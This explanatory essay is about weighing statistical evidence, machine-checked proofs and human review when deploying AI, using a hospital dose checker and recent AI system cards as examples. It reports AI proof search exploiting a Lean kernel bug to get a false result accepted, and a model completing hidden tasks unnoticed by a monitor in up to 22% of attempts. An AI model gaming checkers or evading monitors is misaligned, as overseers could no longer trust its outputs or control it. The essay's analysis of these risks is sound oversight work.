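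Other remedies assume that similar patients need similar doses. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes methods that adjust how they score errors so that harder cases can get wider ranges. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) derives a coverage bound for a method that uses only the past cases nearest to the new one. The bound holds if outcomes vary smoothly enough around that case. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) relies on an estimator whose error stays within a known limit. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but a child with undiagnosed kidney disease may look just like the nearest past patients and need a much lower dose. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software that measures how far a method falls short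 of covering each input, so a hospital can at least look for such gaps.

Conformal methods also work for language models. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) sample many answers from a model, score them with a second program, and keep those that pass a threshold. The threshold is looser for harder prompts, where a single threshold would too often exclude every correct answer. The method guarantees that the kept answers include at least one correct answer at the chosen rate. A doctor who receives four doses, one of which is probably right, still has to choose between them. If every answer the model produced is wrong, no threshold can yield a set that contains a correct one.

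### Proofs that a machine can check

A reader who can follow every step of a mathematical proof doesn't need to know how often its author has been right. Proof assistants such as Lean automate this check. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, distinguishes the tactic engine, which proposes proofs, from the kernel, which accepts or rejects them. The proposals could come from an AI system that fails 99 times out of 100. Its failures use computing time, but the kernel rejects them, and a proof that passes is as good as one by a famous mathematician.

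In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena.

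This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and an error in a manuscript picked at random would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, whatever the error rate in the rest of the release.

Even so, a reader has to find out what the Lean code proves. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. In such cases, a reader who relied only on the words "checked in Lean" would have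 a guarantee for a different claim from the one they cared about.

The specification gap is the difference between what someone wants to establish and what the formal statement means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

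Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. This is a good argument, but it shows only that the definitions are probably right, and Lean can't check it.

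The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs whose authors might be trying to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. The reader writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using several independently written kernels. The reader must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels, and that the trusted file states what the reader meant.

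### Verified software and guaranteed safe AI

Programmers can prove theorems about software too. Suppose the hospital installs a small program after the dose checker, and engineers prove that the program never releases any order unless the dose is below the limit for that drug and the recorded weight. The proof covers all 100,000 orders in the coming year, including any that an attacker might write. It supports the deployment claim itself for one kind of serious failure, a dose over the limit, so for that failure the managers don't need a representative sample or the 5.8 million clean test orders that a statistical argument required.

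The proof covers only what the program does with the data it receives. If a nurse enters the weight of a 20-kilogram child in pounds, the program will treat the child as weighing 44 kilograms and allow more than twice the proper limit. The theorem also doesn't rule out doses that are too low, so a program that released no orders would satisfy it.

Verified programs can also fail because of the software around them. The computer scientist regehr (2026) discussed an experiment in which someone ran formally verified code on many unusual inputs and found problems. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting code whose correctness was an assumption of the proof. regehr had a very similar experience about 15 years earlier with CompCert, a verified compiler. Verified software is therefore still worth testing, though a proof is already very useful if it narrows the search for bugs to the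 surrounding code.

Proving things about an AI system's own answers is much harder. For some image classifiers, engineers can prove that no change to a picture's pixels below a certain size will alter its label. But nobody can prove that the label "wolf" is right, because there is no formal definition of a wolf.

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI are meant to avoid this difficulty by requiring a proof about an action's consequences. They combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that allows an action only if there is a proof that it meets the specification in the model. The AI system that suggests the action then doesn't need to be trusted, just as a Lean proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Some versions require only a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

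Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the world. For a gentamicin order, it would have to describe how this child's kidneys will clear the drug, and if the model is wrong, a dose with a valid proof could still do harm. A supporter can reply that the model may be cautious instead of exact. If a dose is harmless at every level of kidney function from normal to severe failure, it is harmless for this child, whose kidney function must fall in that range. This reply works when a cautious model still allows useful actions. But a gentamicin dose that is safe for failing kidneys may be too weak to cure an infection in a child with healthy kidneys, and the verifier would then have to reject every dose that works. The proposals therefore seem most promising for machines and software, which people design to behave predictably, and least promising for medicine.

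### Review by a person

A pharmacist can apply standards that nobody has written down, and might notice, for example, that a dose within every formal limit makes no sense for a patient who is about to go home. Human review is therefore the natural check where a specification is missing, but its value depends on what the pharmacist does when reviewing.

Finding an answer plausible may give very little assurance that it is right. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers from the Apple model, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They then trained classifiers to tell the right answers from the wrong ones by 15 features that any reader could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. The best classifier scored within 0.07 of chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that a reader can't rely on how an answer sounds, though an expert might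 still spot the errors by knowing things about the subject that the classifiers didn't.

A pharmacist who calculates the dose before looking at the system's answer provides a much better check. If the system's dose had been wrong, the two doses would probably have differed, so their agreement is sensitive evidence in Enoch and colleagues' sense. The check can catch only mistakes that the two calculations don't share. If both use the weight in the patient's record and it belongs to someone else, comparing the doses won't reveal the mistake.

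A pharmacist's check can catch far fewer errors than expected if the pharmacist and the system make the same mistakes. The managers expect about 200 errors a year, so a pharmacist who caught 80% of them would miss 40. But about 120 of the 200 errors concern children. If the pharmacist looked up children's limits in the same faulty table as the system, all 120 would get through, along with 16 of the 80 errors in adults' orders, for a total of 136. The pharmacist would also see about 499 correct answers for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay vigilant. The hospital could measure how well the checks work by adding known errors of each type to the queue and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

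Human and machine checks can also support each other. In an exchange between Makarius and Paulson, two developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, Paulson recommends writing proofs that a mathematician can read without software as well as ones that a program can check. A mathematician is more likely to notice an odd definition, while a kernel is more likely to detect a missing case late in a long proof.

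### Does every guarantee rest on a record?

Counting the errors that pharmacists catch gives the hospital another success rate. A sceptic can argue that every guarantee so far also rests on one. People trust a proof because Lean accepted it, and they trust Lean because its kernel has so rarely accepted anything false. They trust the pharmacist because of the pharmacist's record on past calculations. The sceptic concludes that a case-specific guarantee is only an indirect statistic, so the hospital might as well rely on the dose checker's own record.

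The sceptic is right that the checkers need records, and Lean's has flaws. On 28 July 2026, its developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The exploit worked even under the strict check with comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't share the bug, but it had recently had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, three days before the fix. The disproof depended on the bug. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more such bugs, which AI systems had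 helped to find.

The guarantee still adds something to the statistics. Like the eyewitness's success rate in Blue Bus, the kernel's record is a reason to believe a separate piece of evidence, here the kernel's verdict on this particular proof. A false step in the proof would almost certainly have led the kernel to reject it, but would not have changed the author's past success rate.

The check also makes the author's record matter far less. Let *v* be the share of an author's proofs that are valid, and *e* the probability that the kernel accepts an invalid one. Assuming the kernel accepts every valid proof, the chance that an accepted proof is invalid is

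(1 − v)e / (v + (1 − v)e)

If *e* is one in a million, a proof that passes the check has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when its author is right half the time, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance when its author is right only 1% of the time. The author's record still affects the risk, but most people would accept either proof once it had passed the check, though they wouldn't accept either one unchecked.

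The statistics now concern the kernel, which is a gain because the kernel is simpler. It does one narrow job under fixed rules, so people can read its code, write rival versions and even prove things about it. Carneiro has proved parts of a Lean kernel correct and found a soundness bug along the way. The proofs are themselves written in Lean, so they can't remove all doubt about Lean, but the bug was real. The kernel's record also covers every proof it has checked, while the dose checker's record on gentamicin for children covers only five orders.

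That large record depends on most authors not having tried to fool the kernel. An AI system that searches for any output the kernel will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof, and for such an author *e* could be close to 1. The kernel's record with honest authors is then a poor guide, just as ordinary orders are a poor guide to an attacker's. So it makes sense to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, even if nobody intends harm.

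Some specifications, such as the hospital's maximum doses, depend on statistics, unlike an exact mathematical statement whose definitions people have checked. Researchers set the limit for gentamicin by observing how earlier patients reacted to it. Engineers can prove that the program never exceeds this limit, but whether the limit is safe for tonight's child depends on whether the child is like those patients.

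## Combining statistics and guarantees in a deployment argument

The hospital's managers have a test record, a proof about a blocking program and pharmacists who can check doses. None of these alone justifies running the dose checker for a year. The record can't rule out rare fatal errors, the proof covers only doses above a limit, and checking every order costs more than it saves. Engineers who run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms face similar decisions. They combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

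The main claim of an assurance case describes how people will use the system and what result would be acceptable. The authors then present their evidence, such as test results and proofs, and argue that it supports the claim. They also list rebuttals, meaning ways the argument could be wrong, and either answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk.

### A case for the dose checker

A narrow claim is easier to support. In Zhao's example, a company accepts one version of a customer-support system for a limited time, only for billing disputes, and only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5%. A test of 119 independent conversations with no severe failures would be enough to meet that bound.

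The hospital's managers could make a similar claim. For one year, on the general wards where the test orders came from, the current version of the checker will let through fewer wrong doses than the staff would, and no dose above the limit for a patient's weight will reach that patient. The claim leaves out intensive care and chemotherapy. Suppose that 100,000 orders a year still fall under it, 2,000 of them for children. The case might look like this:

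| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| On adults' orders, the checker makes fewer errors than the staff | 8 errors in 9,800 test orders | Next year's orders may differ from the tested ones |
| A pharmacist catches most errors on children's orders | Results from known errors planted in the queue | The pharmacist may use the same faulty dose table as the checker |
| The blocking program releases no dose above the limit for the recorded weight | A machine-checked proof | The recorded weight may be wrong |
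| The hospital will notice if the checker gets much worse | A weekly audit with a rule for stopping | Many patients may receive wrong doses first |

The argument about adults is statistical. Eight errors in 9,800 orders are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.16%, well below the staff's 0.5%. The managers could answer the rebuttal by comparing the drugs and patients in the test with those on the wards.

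The checker's 6% error rate on children's orders is much worse than the staff's, so the managers rely on a pharmacist who calculates each dose before seeing the checker's answer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that human oversight can exist on paper while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to use it. With five or six children's orders a day, the pharmacist should have enough time, but also needs a separate source for children's dose limits and permission to overrule the checker.

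Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend letting a model propose actions but having something outside the model authorise them, as the blocking program does. They want such controls to block an action if it is unclear whose instructions the model is following. By the same logic, the program should send an order to a pharmacist if the patient's weight is not recorded. It could also reject weights that are implausible for the patient's age. A wrong but plausible weight would still get through, and the managers have to accept that risk.

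For the audit, suppose pharmacists recheck 200 randomly chosen adult orders each week, before anyone gives the drug. The hospital will stop using the checker if they find four or more errors in any four-week period, which covers 800 rechecked orders. If the error rate stays at 0.08%, this rule has only about a 6% chance of stopping the checker needlessly during the year. If the rate rises to 1%, the rule has a 96% chance of stopping it after one full period, but by then the checker will have made about 75 errors on adults' orders. If the rate rises only to the staff's error rate of 0.5%, the chance of stopping after one period is 57%.

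The audit costs 52,000 units a year and should catch about eight errors. The expected cost of the whole policy is then about 205,000 units, roughly half the cost of running the checker alone.

One ordinary error in an audit is no surprise, but if even one dose above the limit reaches a patient, an assumption the managers relied on is false. They should stop the system at once and find out which one.

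Someone could still die under this policy. For example, a dose below the limit could kill a patient with undiagnosed kidney disease. The managers haven't claimed that such deaths won't happen, and they should make that clear to whoever approves the case.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some industries set numerical targets for such systems. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels:

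| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The first column of figures is for systems that a plant rarely needs. If a plant needs an emergency valve once in ten years, and the valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time, it will fail to prevent an accident about once in 10,000 years.

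Civil aviation has a similar scale, and its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is at the top. A failure that could kill a few of the people on board should occur less than once in 10 million hours, and a failure that would significantly reduce the aircraft's safety margins should occur less than once in 100,000 hours.

Showing that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours would take about 34,000 years of failure-free running, by the rule of three. At the strictest levels, the standards therefore rely heavily on how engineers design and build a system. At level 4, for instance, IEC 61508 highly recommends that engineers specify the software mathematically. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, doesn't assign failure rates to software. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace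 each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This work can reveal faults that would almost never appear in use. If a program has a branch that runs only when two sensors fail in the same second, random testing may never reach it, but an engineer who has to account for every branch will examine it. Such evidence is weaker because nobody knows how much meeting each objective lowers the failure rate.

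It also works poorly for AI. A trained model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "respect the limit for children" to particular ones. The managers are therefore right to base their strictest claim on the blocking program, which is short enough for an engineer to read.

### Two lines of argument

Britain's nuclear regulator wants two lines of argument for important safety software, one showing that the developers built it well and the other based on independent checks of the finished product. If a hidden flaw undermines one argument, the other may still support the claim that the software is safe.

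How much a second argument helps depends on what it has in common with the first. Suppose the hospital has two arguments that no patient will receive a dose above the limit for their weight, one from tests of the checker and one from the proof about the blocking program. The managers think each argument has a 10% chance of depending on something false. If these chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both do.

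But both arguments assume that the weights in the hospital's records are right. If there is a 5% chance that many of them are wrong, and this accounts for about half the doubt about each argument, the probability that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second argument has only roughly halved the doubt, whereas an independent one would have cut it to a tenth. To reduce the doubt much further, the managers would have to check the shared assumption, for example by having nurses reweigh a sample of patients. A third argument that relies on the same records would hardly help.

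Good results can even weaken the argument that relies on them. Suppose a program marks the checker's answers, and the managers think there is a 1% chance that the program is broken and passes everything. They are also sure that the checker gets at least one order in 1,000 wrong. If the program then reports no errors in 10,000 orders, they should be more than 99% sure that the program is broken.

### Two releases in 2026

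AI developers now publish documents that resemble assurance cases. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, was for approved users. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this release, the company uses different kinds of evidence for different dangers:

| Claim | Main evidence | Type of support |
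|---|---|---|
| The model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons | Experts who worked with it reported weak ideas and poor judgement | Incapacity |
| It can't replace Anthropic's own researchers | Staff used it in their daily work | Incapacity |
| The public version gives attackers no more help than an older model | Classifiers detect dangerous requests and redirect them | Safeguards |
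| It rarely works around controls | This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Observed frequency |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous hidden aims | Anthropic audited its behaviour, training data and internal workings | Examination of this model |

An incapacity claim has an advantage over a failure rate because, if a model really can't do something, it doesn't matter how often people ask or how cleverly they phrase the request. But to support such a claim, testers have to get the model's best work out of it. The outside experts generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspects that this version had more serious weaknesses than the released one, and accepts that this modestly reduces its confidence. The experts also disagreed with each other. Two of the chemists compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while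 a third gave it a score of zero.

Claims that a model is incapable of something can also become outdated as models improve. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that had faced a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly more capable of undermining its oversight.

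Whether a 22% success rate is reassuring depends on how many hidden actions the harm would require. Suppose each action had an independent 22% chance of success. A plan that needed ten of them would succeed about once in four million attempts, but a single irreversible action would succeed more than a fifth of the time. Anthropic (2025) made a similar distinction about an older model, for which it had strong evidence against harm that would require long, reliable work without detection, and weaker evidence against harm from one-off actions. The test also measures only what a model can do when given the task, not how often it would try.

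The safeguards are the main reason for letting the public use Fable 5.1. When the classifiers detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, they usually pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. They did this consistently in Anthropic's tests, so the company infers that Fable 5.1 offers attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The inference is good for requests like those in the tests, but attackers will look for requests that the classifiers miss. Anthropic considers finding them extremely difficult but not impossible.

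Safeguards also have to be switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The hospital could make the same mistake if one ward sent its orders to the pharmacy by a route that bypassed the blocking program.

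The card also relies on Anthropic's longer *Risk Report* (2026). The report gives four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims their developers didn't intend) that nobody has noticed. The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the assessment of their behaviour. They aren't fully independent, because if models are better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic believes, the good behaviour of earlier models and the good results of the assessment both become weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations.

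The argument for Claude Opus 5, released in July, was mainly a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already publicly available and which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a claim of relative incapacity. Anthropic also examined Opus 5, found no new worrying traits, and cited tests of how well the model could act covertly. Its biological safeguards were less extensive because it was weaker than Mythos 5.

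Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change covered the model behind Fable 5, so the standard that Opus 5 had met in July became less reassuring.

A developer can also limit who uses a model. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The managers did something similar when they left out intensive care.

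### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Software that checks drug doses would normally count as high-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The requirements were due to apply to such devices from August 2027, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. They don't yet bind the company that sells the hospital its checker.

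The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A developer that published only the average error rate of 0.2% would probably not satisfy the Act, since the error rate for children is 6%.

The risk management rules require the developer to identify foreseeable dangers and reduce them until both the remaining risk from each one and the overall risk are acceptable. The developer must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. These rules cover more than average performance, but they concern types of danger and groups of people, not single answers.

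The rules on human oversight come closest to protecting the individual patient. The people who oversee a system must be able to stop it, and to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also know that people tend to rely too much on automated answers. The doctor can therefore reject tonight's dose, but the rules don't require anyone to check it.

The Act does require a check on individual results for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some police and border work. Lawmakers evidently knew how to demand a case-specific guarantee, and they did so where a mistake could lead the police to the wrong person. For most other high-risk systems, they required only that the risk be acceptable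 and that people be able to intervene.

General-purpose models such as Claude have had separate rules since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but this again provides little evidence about any single answer.

### When the decision comes first

People who have already decided to use a system can write an assurance case to justify that decision. They will naturally look for evidence that supports it and spend less time looking for rebuttals. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry found that those who prepared and approved its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

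Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's release in November: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and agrees with the company that the new model doesn't cross its second threshold for biological weapons. But the company should explain what score would have crossed it. Without such a figure, the company can always conclude that a slightly better model falls just short.

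Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. In September, Anthropic thought its models had not crossed the threshold for it, partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Shortly before the November release, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. With an estimate this close to a doubling, a company could defend either verdict.

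Defenders of assurance cases can reply that people also rationalise decisions without writing anything down. A written case at least gives critics specific steps to challenge. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* challenged the February report in this way and found that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

The strength of this reply depends on how independent the reviewers are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR using only the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but under such terms the public may never see the most critical reviews. The reviewers expect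 different terms in future.

A decision is harder to rationalise if the conditions for reversing it are already fixed. The hospital's managers chose the limit of four errors in 800 orders before the audit began. A manager who wants to keep the checker running after the fourth error will have to break that rule openly.
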